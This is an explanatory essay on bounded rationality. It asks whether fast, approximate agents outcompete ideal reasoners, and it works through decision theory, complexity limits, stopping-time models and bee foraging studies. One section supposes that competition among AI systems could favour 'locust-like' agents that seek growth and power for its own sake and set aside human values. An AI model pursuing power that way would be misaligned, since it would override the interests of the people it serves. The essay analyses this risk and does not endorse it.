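# Do fast, less accurate agents outcompete slow, ideal reasoners? Bounded rationality in advanced AI and the survival of human values

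## What exactly is being claimed?

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has long used an imaginary agent called the ideal reasoner. It holds a degree of belief in every possible hypothesis, revises those beliefs correctly whenever it learns something, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Its computing takes no time or resources. Real agents, whether people, firms or AI systems, are bounded agents, meaning that their time, memory and computing power are limited and their choices depend on those limits. One can build an argument from this difference that connects how fast agents think to what happens to human values.

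A quiz with a buzzer shows how a fast, less accurate agent can start to outcompete a slow, ideal reasoner. Two contestants must say whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants, and the first correct answer wins €90. One answers within a second, using a rule of thumb that is right two times in three. The other takes a minute to look up the figures and is never wrong, but gets a turn only when the first has failed. Over many such questions, the quick contestant averages €60 a question and the careful one €30.

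The full argument has five steps:

1. Ideal reasoning takes time.
2. Rivals and the world do not wait for it to finish.
3. So bounded agents gain resources at the expense of ideal ones.
4. So bounded agents shape the future.
5. So the fate of human values depends on what those agents value.

It is a fact that any physical machine needs time to reason ideally, and that in some settings the world changes in the meantime. Prices move while a trader thinks, but a theorem stays the same while someone tries to prove it. The claim that bounded agents gain at the expense of ideal ones is theory, and it also assumes that being late is worse than being wrong. If the contestants were fined €150 for each wrong answer, the quick one's average would drop to €10, while the careful one would still take €30. The claim about who shapes the future is theory too, since it assumes that early gains last and compound.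 Only the final step concerns values, and it is about whose values would matter, not whether anyone should welcome them.

### The ideal reasoner and its limits

Bayes' rule, which governs the ideal reasoner's beliefs, fits on one line. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The left side is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is seen, and P(H) is its probability before. Suppose a list has 100 cities, 20 of them large, and 16 of the large cities and 8 of the 80 small ones have a top-division football team. Someone draws a city at random. The ideal reasoner starts with a 20% probability that the city is large, then learns that it has a team. Of the 24 cities with teams, 16 are large, so the probability rises to about 67%. The formula gives the same result, since 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

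With a single clue, this takes seconds. The ideal reasoner does it for every hypothesis and all its evidence at once, including clues that overlap. No real machine could finish that work on most sizeable problems.

To choose an action, the ideal reasoner combines its beliefs with its values. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If only money matters, the bet's expected value is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20, or €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero.

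This recipe ignores the cost of calculation. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed this out in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would end in paradox, though he could not prove it.

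In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing "the global rationality of economic man" as the standard with a kind of rational behaviour that suits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, in the environments where they live. He introduced the name "bounded rationality" two years later.

Simon's limits include knowledge and computing power, but the argument about competition depends mostly on latency, the time between observing a situation and acting on it. A correct decision can be worthless if it comes too late. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for the general public, gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use.

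The argument extends from one contest to the long run through selection, the process by which agents that gain more resources or copies become a larger share of the whole. If two groups of agents start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% a round while the other grows by 5%, the first holds about 91% of the total after fifty rounds. The second group then has more than eleven times the resources it started with. Whether it has lost depends on whether the things it cares about require a certain share of all resources or only a certain amount.

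### Two opponents for the quick agent

An ideal reasoner in the strict sense cannot lose to a faster agent, because it spends no time thinking. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) describe a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has. But choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so they conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. They also describe a calculatively rational agent, which could exist at least in theory and eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to think. This is the slow, ideal reasoner in the report's question, and it loses when time is short.

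Beating a reasoner that always completes its full calculation proves little, because almost any sensible rule does better if the situation changes before the calculation ends. The win is also a weak basis for forecasts about AI, since it is hard to see who would enter such a machine in a contest it could never finish in time. If no ideal reasoners are deployed, bounded agents will shape the future by default, regardless of their speed.

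A tougher opponent is the best reasoner possible within the same time and on the same machine. This agent may also guess, skip clues and stop early, but it does so as well as the machine allows. AI researchers have formalized this idea as bounded optimality. By definition, no other program on that machine does better on average in that environment, so a quick, rough agent can at most match it. A win over the calculating agent therefore shows the value of finishing in time, not that roughness is an advantage. A more accurate agent that also finished in time would have won by more.

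When all the contestants are bounded, they differ in how they use the time they have, and the one who thinks more can win. If contestants must wait ten seconds before buzzing, one who spends that time recalling a second and a third clue will beat one who stopped at the first, provided the extra clues help.

The ideal is still useful. Thorstad, a philosopher who defends a theory of bounded rationality, says explicitly that he is not arguing against the need for ideal epistemology, the study of what perfect reasoners ought to believe. An agent that imitates the ideal well is still not ideal. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational* argues that people are still bounded, since cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian mostly assume algorithms that approximate Bayesian computation, and the success of their models does not establish that people meet the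 Bayesian standard.

### How the argument took shape on the forums

Much of the informal debate took place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Its members tended to treat human biases as defects of a badly built mind that only roughly follows the laws of probability. In *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, Sotala (2009) presented the opposing view "in the interest of fairness": perfect Bayesian reasoning is computationally intractable, and human mental shortcuts may come close to the best possible use of the computing power people have.

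Sotala's evidence was a 1996 article by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. They built on Simon's idea of satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Their main example is Take the Best, a heuristic, or simple rule that ignores some of the available information. Someone using it to judge which of two cities is larger first checks whether they recognise only one, and if so picks that one. If they recognise both, they check the clue they rank highest, such as whether the city has a football team, and then the next, until a clue favours one city, which they pick without checking the remaining clues.

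Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested 500 simulated people, with varying amounts of knowledge, on all 3,403 pairs of 83 cities. They compared Take the Best with five methods that use more of the information, including multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that weighs all the clues together. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, Take the Best was right 65.8% of the time, which tied for first place. It also looked up far fewer clues than the other methods. A cruder rule that picks its clues at random still reached 64.5%.

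If choosing clues at random lowers accuracy by little more than one percentage point, as the last figure indicates, careful thought hardly helps on this task, and quick rules will look good on it. One reader of *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* raised a similar suspicion, that the competition would have been easy to rig. The reply was that the article had tried only this problem, though later research had tried others. The competition also included no ideal Bayesian, and nothing was timed. Being fast meant consulting fewer clues. So the experiment shows that a rough rule can match more laborious bounded methods on one task, but it doesn't compare a quick agent with an ideal one. Sotala was not fully persuaded by the view he had presented. In a comment that is evidently his, he denies that human algorithms are "anywhere close to optimal".

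The readers applied the point to AI. They supposed that a rational system without shortcuts might need ten or more times the processing power to cope with the real world, so the first AIs would probably be "jury-rigged" and have cognitive biases of their own. Another reader complained that the discussion compared only Bayesian inference and evolved habits, and left out a third candidate, "algorithm X", the best way of deciding with the resources at hand. One defender of Bayes more or less accepted this, saying that Bayesian reasoning is optimal for accuracy given the data, which is different from accuracy given the processing power.

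One exchange in the same thread did concern a contest between agents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run tournaments in which computer programs met repeatedly and could cooperate or cheat. A very simple program, Tit-for-Tat, won by copying its opponent's last move. Someone cited this as another success for fast and frugal strategies, and someone replied that saving computation is not why Tit-for-Tat wins. A reader then suggested rerunning the tournament with a penalty for longer algorithms, which would have come much closer to testing whether agents that compute less win.

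The most explicit preference for quick agents over Bayesian ones comes from Phil Goetz, in an aside in a comment on whether knowledge and creative activity have limits. He wrote that Bayesian reasoners are likely only in a universe with a finite number of useful concepts, and that otherwise it would be preferable to be a non-Bayesian who reasons over more complex concepts "using faster algorithms". This falls short of the claim in the five steps. Goetz compared which kind of reasoner it is better to be, without describing any competition between them, and his non-Bayesian benefits as much from the more complex concepts as from the speed.

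Other posts question the contrast in different ways. In *Evolved Bayesians will be biased*, the forum user taw imagines agents whose errors cancel. For example, someone who overrates both the danger of snakes and his own skill at dodging them ends up with the right amount of fear. In the environment that shaped them, such agents could make the same decisions as an ideal Bayesian without the ideal reasoning. Correcting only one of the errors would make their decisions worse. They may also go wrong in a new environment, which matters for any claim that agents selected in one setting will keep winning in the next. *Against strong bayesianism* disputes that the Bayesian ideal is of much use for thinking about either human reasoning or artificial general intelligence.

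### What the winners would want

None of this settles what the successful agents would value, and people can draw opposite conclusions from the same premises.

The hopeful claim is that winners with human-like limits may resemble us. Some of what people prize in each other, such as keeping a promise without working out each time whether doing so benefits them, may be partly a shortcut for minds that cannot calculate everything. Other limited minds might arrive at the same shortcut. But a machine with different hardware and a different history has different limits, so its shortcuts may differ from ours. *Biased AI heuistics* argues that people would have some chance of understanding and addressing a highly capable AI's heuristics if they were human ones, but that an AI with unfamiliar heuristics might be harder to predict than either a human or an idealised agent. One commenter thought this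 too gloomy, because a rule that takes an agent little computation to follow could also be easy for an outsider to predict. The commenter may be right, but a predictable agent can still have the wrong goals.

Resemblance to humans might not be reassuring anyway. Yudkowsky, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggested that humans sometimes evolved to believe they are acting for the good of others, while other adaptations turn the action to their own benefit. His example is the revolutionary who sincerely condemns a corrupt regime and is then corrupted by power. Selection favoured this pattern because it left descendants, whether or not anyone's conscience approved. Competition between AI systems could likewise reward behaviour that people would not endorse.

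The fearful conclusion treats human values as dependent on reflection, the slow examination of what one values and whether an action serves it. Reflection takes time. If delay is a competitive disadvantage, an agent that stops to ask whether it should do something falls behind one that does not, and over many rounds the agents that stop to ask become rare. This assumes that reflection has to happen at the moment of action. Someone who has already thought about honesty at leisure can be honest without pausing, but it is unclear how much of what people care about works that way.

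A related worry doesn't depend on speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that good values may be inherently uncompetitive, even in a world that has solved technical alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He worries about "locust-like" value systems, under which agents seek growth and power for their own sake and devote no resources to beauty or to preventing suffering. An agent with these values could reason as slowly and carefully as any other and still win because of its goals.

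## Why can no real machine reason ideally?

Ideal reasoning about problems of ordinary size would take longer than the universe will last, and the most general version of it can't be completed in any amount of time. The proofs are solid, but they leave a lot of room for very good reasoning that falls short of the ideal.

### How the cost grows

Bayes' rule was easy to apply to a single clue about a city. Suppose the reasoner must now consider several yes-or-no facts, such as whether the city is large, has a football team or is a capital. These facts may be related, so the reasoner needs a probability for every combination of them. Each added fact doubles the number of combinations, so n facts have 2^n. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the last follows from the others, and the complete table (the full joint distribution) needs only 2^n − 1 numbers. Ten facts need 1,023 numbers, thirty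 need more than a billion, and a hundred need about 1.3 × 10^30.

Using the table is no more feasible than storing it. To find the probability that a city with a team is large, the reasoner adds up every entry in which the city is large and has a team, then divides by the sum of every entry in which it has a team. With a hundred facts, even the smaller sum has 2^98 terms.

Choosing among plans has the same problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* works through the philosopher John Pollock's example of a week with 300 decisions. If each decision has only two options, there are 2^300 (about 10^90) possible plans, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

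The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that even keeping one's beliefs free of contradiction takes a lot of computation. Checking them two at a time is not enough. Someone may believe that Anna or Ben is at home, that Anna is out, and that Ben is out. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot. The textbook method is to list every combination of true and false for the underlying propositions in a truth table and look for one that makes all the beliefs true.

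For 140 independent propositions, the table has 2^140 lines, or about 1.4 × 10^42. A computer that checked 10^18 lines a second would need about 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. *Resource Bounded Agents* mistakenly describes these lines as "pairs of beliefs", but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which a laptop could check in a moment.

Better hardware barely helps, because each added proposition doubles the number of lines in a truth table. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a machine that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, it could not finish the table for 138 propositions. A computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more.

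### What the theorems rule out

Computer scientists know of no efficient alternative to a truth table for Cherniak's consistency problem. They call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no efficient method exists for any NP-hard problem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a proof as beyond current techniques. Nobody has found an efficient quantum algorithm for these problems either.

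AI researchers usually replace the full joint distribution with a Bayesian network, which records how each variable's probability depends on the few others that directly influence it. If none of a hundred yes-or-no variables depends directly on more than three others, the network needs at most 800 numbers instead of 10^30. But a short description does not guarantee that answers are quick to compute. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding the most probable combination of values, given the evidence, is NP-hard in general even when the description grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

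In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks, meaning the calculation of some variables' probabilities given the observed values of others, is NP-hard. The reason, as Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, is that a network can encode a consistency problem. One can build such a network in three steps:

1. Give each proposition a variable that is true with probability one half.
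2. Add variables that work out whether each belief is true.
3. Add a final variable that is true only if all the beliefs are.

The final variable has a probability above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent. Anyone who could always calculate that probability efficiently could therefore also solve Cherniak's problem efficiently.

Perhaps an approximate answer would be enough. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby examined this in 1993, using two standards of accuracy. Let p be the true probability, V the estimate and ε the permitted error. An absolute approximation satisfies

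p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε,

and a relative approximation satisfies

p / (1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p × (1 + ε).

If p is 0.02 and ε is 0.1, the absolute standard allows any estimate from 0 to 0.12, while the relative one allows only about 0.018 to 0.022. Dagum and Luby proved that guaranteeing either standard with a deterministic method is NP-hard. For the absolute standard, this applies only when ε is below one half, because always answering one half is never off by more than that. An efficient randomized method that met either standard with high probability would imply efficient randomized methods for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and complexity theorists doubt that such methods exist.

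A machine can take a shortcut by simulating the network many times, keeping the runs that match the evidence and counting how often the hypothesis holds in them. This works well for common evidence, but it fails when the evidence turns up in one run in a trillion, because the machine then throws away almost everything it computes.

### When no amount of time is enough

A Bayesian network covers only the variables someone put into it, whereas the ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff made "every hypothesis" precise in the 1960s. In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program that outputs a sequence of observations. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The reasoner discards programs whose output contradicts what it has seen, and predicts by adding up the weights of the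 rest. After a long run of 010101, the short program that repeats "01" forever far outweighs a longer one that switches to zeros at the next step.

No machine can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Some candidate hypotheses run for a very long time before they produce the right data, others run for ever without producing anything, and no general method can tell them apart. A machine can improve its estimates by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to know how far off they still are. This obstacle is different from NP-hardness, because the predictions are impossible to compute and not just hard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* draws this distinction between impossible and hard functions.

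In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from its environment and tries to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. Here the programs are candidate environments, which take the agent's actions as input and return what it would observe and earn. For every possible plan, including how to respond to later observations, AIXI calculates

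value of plan = sum over programs q of 2^−length(q) × reward(q, plan),

where q ranges over the programs that fit its history so far. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the calculation with the new observation.

AIXI is incomputable because its predictions are. It is also a less definitive ideal than it looks, because its weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this dependence undermines earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. The definition also places the agent outside its environment, so AIXI cannot account for being damaged or modified.

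Hutter designed a computable version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each at most t steps per decision. It first searches for programs that provably never overstate the reward they will earn. At every decision, it runs them all and follows the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl does at least as well as the provably best agent within the same limits.

AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps for each decision. If programs are l = 100 bits long, roughly a dozen typed characters, and each runs for t = 1,000 steps, that is about 1.3 × 10^33 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would take 40 million years to choose one action. The program that AIXItl ends up following needs only a thousand steps, so a rival that happened to be running it already would act far sooner.

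### Knowing everything that follows

The ideal reasoner must also know all the logical consequences of what it believes, a requirement that philosophers call logical omniscience. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls it absurd to conclude that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard basic rules for whole numbers, also knows all their theorems. Leonard Savage's example of a remote digit of π shows the same difficulty with probabilities. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit would give each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance, but an ideal Bayesian must already be certain of it because it follows from the definition of π.

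No algorithm can meet the requirement in first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some" to simple true-or-false logic. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it follows from given premises. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of whether philosophy's ideal agent would have to exceed this limit. In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Artemov and Kuznets (2012) recast the issue as how hard it is to find a proof of the things an agent supposedly knows.

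Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does not require omniscience but keeps much of what made the ideal attractive. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a ticket that pays €1 if the sentence turns out to be true, and the ticket's price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. Simulated traders, each running an efficient strategy, look for mispriced tickets while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The prices must not let any such trader make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for digits that nobody has computed yet. The prices can also reflect a pattern among theorems before the proofs arrive.

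Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this requirement, so logical induction is computable, unlike Solomonoff's method. But the algorithm is far too slow to use. In each round it searches for suitable prices by brute force, and 50 sentences with 100 possible prices each have 10^100 combinations. Its guarantees also concern the long run, with no useful deadline by which the price of a particular sentence will be reasonable, so they are little help to an agent that must decide today.

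### Hard in the worst case

Some people infer from such results that AI's abilities have a low limit. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that making a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, since most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that complexity theorems usually describe the worst case of solving a general problem exactly, which agents seldom have to do.

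The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet people have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities they have found a route within 0.0474% of the optimum. Real problems often have structure that a program can exploit, and most of the computation may go into improving a solution by the last fraction of a percent. Repeating a randomized method also helps, because if one run misses a solution half the time, twenty independent runs will all miss it only about once in a million attempts. An agent can sometimes change the problem too, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that its robots can always determine their position.

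Bayesian inference has its own easy cases. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found an efficient randomized method that gives a relative approximation when the probabilities in a network are not extreme. For each value of a variable, they compared its highest and lowest probability across all the states of the variables that influence it. As Huggins explains, the method works if the ratio of the two does not grow too quickly with network size. Near-certain links make inference hard because they let a network imitate strict logic. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* describes an earlier method, from 1990, that first analyses the network and calculates a limit on its own running time. In a contest, an agent could use that limit to tell in advance whether the answer was sure to arrive before its deadline.

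The reply has limits. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi) shows that, contrary to common belief, several popular ways of relaxing the demand for an exact answer do not make the problem efficiently solvable in theory. Competition may also bring back the worst case. Branwen mentions Quicksort, which usually sorts faster than merge sort but becomes very slow on certain inputs that an attacker can supply. An agent whose shortcuts work on typical problems is similarly exposed if its opponent can choose the problem.

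Still, agents that are all far from perfect can differ greatly in ability. Computer scientists have proved that finding a winning strategy in chess or Go, generalized to boards of any size, is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems above. Yet programs that play imperfectly beat the best humans at both games. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The gap implies that Komodo would score about 94% in a single game. Its advantage would grow over a match, and it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

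Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". That seems right, and it means the quick agent has less of an advantage than one might infer from the huge numbers. The theorems rule out a perfect reasoner, but they also apply to the quick agent, and they do not prevent a more careful competitor from reasoning very well and finishing on time.

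## When does a quick, rough answer beat a slow, correct one?

No real agent reasons ideally, so every agent stops thinking before it has considered everything. An agent that stops early can take opportunities that would disappear while it kept thinking, but it also makes mistakes that more thought would have prevented. The best time to stop depends on how fast the opportunities disappear and how serious the mistakes are.

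### When to stop thinking

A small model makes this exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real agent. An agent faces a question with two possible answers. Without thinking it can only guess, so it is right half the time. After it has thought for a time t,

accuracy = 1 − ½e^(−kt),

where k measures how quickly thinking helps. If k = 1 and the unit of time is a minute, the error rate falls from 50% to about 18% after one minute, 7% after two and 2.5% after three.

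Meanwhile, the opportunity may vanish because a rival takes it or the world changes. The probability that it remains at time t is e^(−λt), so it lasts one minute on average when λ = 1 and six seconds when λ = 10. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and one that comes too late earns nothing.

The average payoff is the chance that the opportunity is still there, multiplied by the average result of answering. A wrong answer misses out on the 1 and costs c as well, so

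payoff(t) = e^(−λt) × [1 − (1 + c) × ½e^(−kt)].

Writing A for (1 + c)/2 turns this into

payoff(t) = e^(−λt) − A × e^(−(λ+k)t).

At the best stopping time t*, the payoff has stopped rising and has not begun to fall, so its rate of change is zero:

−λ × e^(−λt) + A(λ + k) × e^(−(λ+k)t) = 0.

Dividing by e^(−λt) and rearranging gives e^(−kt) = λ / [A(λ + k)], and taking logarithms gives

t* = (1/k) × ln[A(λ + k) / λ].

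If the result is negative, the agent should answer at once. Otherwise, its accuracy at t* is 1 − λ / [(1 + c)(λ + k)]. With k = 1, this works out as follows:

| λ (speed of expiry) | c (cost of an error) | Best thinking time | Accuracy | Chance of being in time | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.40 | 95% | 79% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 55% | 39% | 0.04 |
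| 1 | 9 | 2.30 | 95% | 10% | 0.05 |

When opportunities expire fast enough, an agent does best by answering with accuracy barely above chance. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 9 brings the optimal accuracy at λ = 1 back to 95%, even though nine in ten opportunities expire before the agent answers.

Suppose two agents with fixed habits each face their own series of opportunities with λ = 1. The quick agent always answers after 0.69 minutes and the slow one after 2.30. If the penalty for an error is 1, the quick agent averages 0.25 per opportunity and the slow one 0.09. If the penalty is 9, the slow agent does better, gaining 0.05 on average while the quick one loses 0.75.

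If errors carry no penalty and opportunities expire at least as fast as thinking helps (λ ≥ k), t* is zero and the agent should guess immediately.

A fast thinker can also be an accurate one. With λ = 1 and c = 1, an agent with k = 10 does best to answer after 0.24 minutes, when it is right 95% of the time. It is both quicker and more accurate than the agent with k = 1. Accuracy at the best stopping time depends on the ratio of λ to k, so thinking ten times faster exactly makes up for a world that moves ten times faster.

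The model's assumption that thinking improves an answer smoothly from the start favors quick agents, because some calculations give nothing useful until they finish. Stopping a long division halfway still gives some of the digits, but an agent that stops halfway through a proof may have nothing.

### A race between two agents

In a race, each agent's deadline depends on when its rival finishes. Suppose two agents are looking for the fault in a machine, and the first to name it wins. The fast agent makes an average of ten attempts an hour, at random times, and each has a 20% chance of being right. The slow agent averages one attempt an hour, also at random times, and is always right.

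If errors carry no penalty, only right answers matter. The fast agent produces 10 × 0.2 = 2 right answers an hour and the slow one produces 1. If these arrive at random, theLIKELIHOOD that the fast agent gets one first and wins is its share of the combined rate, 2 / (2 + 1), or 2/3.

Now suppose that the fast agent's first error eliminates it. Three things can happen first:

- The fast agent answers correctly (2 times an hour) and wins.
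- The fast agent answers wrongly (8 times an hour) and is out, so the slow agent wins whenever it finishes.
- The slow agent answers (once an hour) and wins.

The combined rate is 11 an hour, so the fast agent wins with probability 2/11, or about 18%. Most of the slow agent's wins come from the fast agent's mistakes rather than from finishing first.

If the fast agent can survive one error but a second eliminates it, it wins about 31% of the time. To have a better than even chance, it must be able to survive four errors or be more accurate. The accuracy it needs is just over 10% when errors carry no penalty, but more than 55% when a single error eliminates it.

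The random timing also matters, because it sometimes lets the slow agent finish early. If both agents worked at a regular pace, the fast one would make nine attempts before the slow one finished its first. If errors carried no penalty, the probability that at least one of those nine was right would be 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87%.

This assumes that each new attempt has a fresh 20% chance. Suppose instead that the fast agent understands one machine in five and gives useless answers about the rest, however often it tries. Then it can win only on the machines it understands, where it beats the slow agent 10 times out of 11. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 10/11, which is again about 18%, even though errors carry no penalty. Many quick attempts are better than one only if they go wrong in different ways.

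### What a more reliable answer costs

Both examples assume how accurate each agent is. Statisticians have worked out how much evidence an agent needs to reach a given accuracy, at least when choosing between two hypotheses. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald developed with industrial quality control in mind (*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, 1945). Its user collects observations until the evidence is strong enough, rather than fixing their number in advance.

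Suppose a bag contains either 60% red balls and 40% blue ones, or the reverse. An agent has to say which, and may draw as many balls as it likes, returning each one to the bag. Every draw is then a clue that is 60% reliable. The test works like this:

1. Start with even odds between the two hypotheses.
2. Multiply the odds of "mostly red" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 after a red ball, and divide them by 1.5 after a blue one.
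3. Stop when the odds in favour of either hypothesis reach (1 − α)/α, where α is the error rate the agent will accept.

To keep its error rate to 5%, the agent needs odds of at least 19 to 1. A red ball and a blue ball cancel out, so only the lead of one colour over the other counts. A lead of seven gives odds of about 17 to 1 and a lead of eight about 26 to 1, so the agent stops at eight.

The average number of draws is approximately

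(1 − 2α) × ln[(1 − α)/α] / (0.2 × ln 1.5).

The numerator is the average distance that the logarithm of the odds has to move, and the denominator is how far it moves with each draw. For error rates of 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the formula gives about 33, 56, 85 and 114 draws, so each of the last two tenfold cuts in the error rate takes about 29 more draws. The formula ignores overshoot, the usual jump of the odds past the target instead of onto it. With overshoot included, the first three figures rise to 37, 59 and 90, and the actual error rates are a little lower than the targets.

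An agent that fixed the number of draws in advance and went with the majority would need about 65 draws for an error rate of 5%. The sequential test needs fewer draws on average because it stops early when the evidence happens to be clear. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer draws on average, so the best possible trade-off between speed and accuracy is known exactly for this simple problem.

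The careful agent makes a good trade. By accepting an error rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, it takes about 2.6 times as long but makes a fiftieth as many errors. Still, if the supply of bags is endless and drawing balls takes up all the time, the rougher agent earns more per draw until an error loses about eleven times as much as a right answer earns.

The quality of the evidence matters much more. If each draw were 51% reliable instead of 60%, even an error rate of 5% would take about 3,300 draws. The draws must also be independent. Ten newspapers that copied the same report amount to one observation, and an agent that counts them as ten will stop too soon.

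### Drift and diffusion

Psychologists use a continuous version of the same idea, the drift-diffusion model, to explain how long people and animals take to make simple choices. Roger Ratcliff applied it to memory in 1978. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* describes it as the limit of a random walk, in which the steps become ever smaller and more frequent. The lead of red over blue turns into a quantity X that changes continuously:

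dX = μ dt + σ dW.

Here μ is the drift, the average rate at which the evidence points towards the right answer. The term σ dW adds random noise of strength σ. The agent chooses one answer when X reaches an upper boundary B, and the other when it reaches −B. If X starts at zero, then

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2μB/σ²)),

average time = (B/μ) × tanh(μB/σ²),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With μ, σ and B all equal to 1, the agent errs 12% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time. Moving the boundaries out to 2 cuts the errors to 1.8% but raises the average time to 1.93. Doubling the drift instead also cuts the errors to 1.8%, and it shortens the time to 0.48. An agent can thus be quick for two very different reasons. It may settle for less evidence, which makes it rougher, or it may extract more from each moment, which does not.

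In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues showed that the drift-diffusion model carries out the continuous form of Wald's test, and they worked out which boundary earns the most reward per unit of time. The model also fits Bayes' rule. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* describes the best policy as a pair of thresholds on the logarithm of the posterior odds, which adds what the agent has learned to what it believed at the start. If the agent already thinks that "mostly red" is 80% likely, it reaches 95% after a lead of four red balls instead of eight. So an agent can weigh its evidence exactly as the ideal reasoner would and still answer quickly by stopping sooner.

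The best boundaries sometimes change during a decision. In *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) studied choices in which the agent receives whatever it picks, such as one of two snacks. They found that the boundaries should move closer together as time passes, so the agent needs less evidence to choose. If two snacks still seem equally good after a minute, they are probably almost equally good, and picking the worse one loses little. Tajima and colleagues add that diffusion models stop being optimal when certain assumptions about the task are relaxed.

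### Bees that hurry and bees that look

Foraging bumblebees constantly trade speed against accuracy. Flowers of nearly the same colour can hold very different amounts of nectar, and a bee that inspects each one for longer visits fewer. *Visual Search and Decision Making in Bees* (Skorupski, Spaethe and Chittka, 2006) describes an experiment that Chittka and colleagues published in 2003. The researchers projected virtual flowers in two very similar colours onto the wall of a flight arena. One colour came with sugar solution and the other with plain water. Bees that took longer to choose were right more often.

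Then the researchers replaced the water with bitter quinine, which made errors more unpleasant. All ten bees became more accurate, and nine took longer, though four of those nine slowed only slightly. These four had apparently been making mistakes they could have avoided without much delay, so part of their inaccuracy came from the mild penalty for errors, not from haste.

An animal that chooses correctly more often may not gather more food. Wang, Chittka and Ings (2018) measured both accuracy and food gathered in *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics*. They let bumblebees forage among 16 artificial flowers, half of them dark yellow and half slightly lighter. For 30 of the 40 bees they analysed, the dark flowers supplied a 50% sugar solution and the light ones a 20% solution. For the other ten, the light flowers supplied quinine instead. After each bee had made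 200 choices, the researchers put model crab spiders on two of the eight dark flowers, and the bee made another 200 choices. When it landed on a flower with a spider, padded pincers held it for two seconds and it got no sugar.

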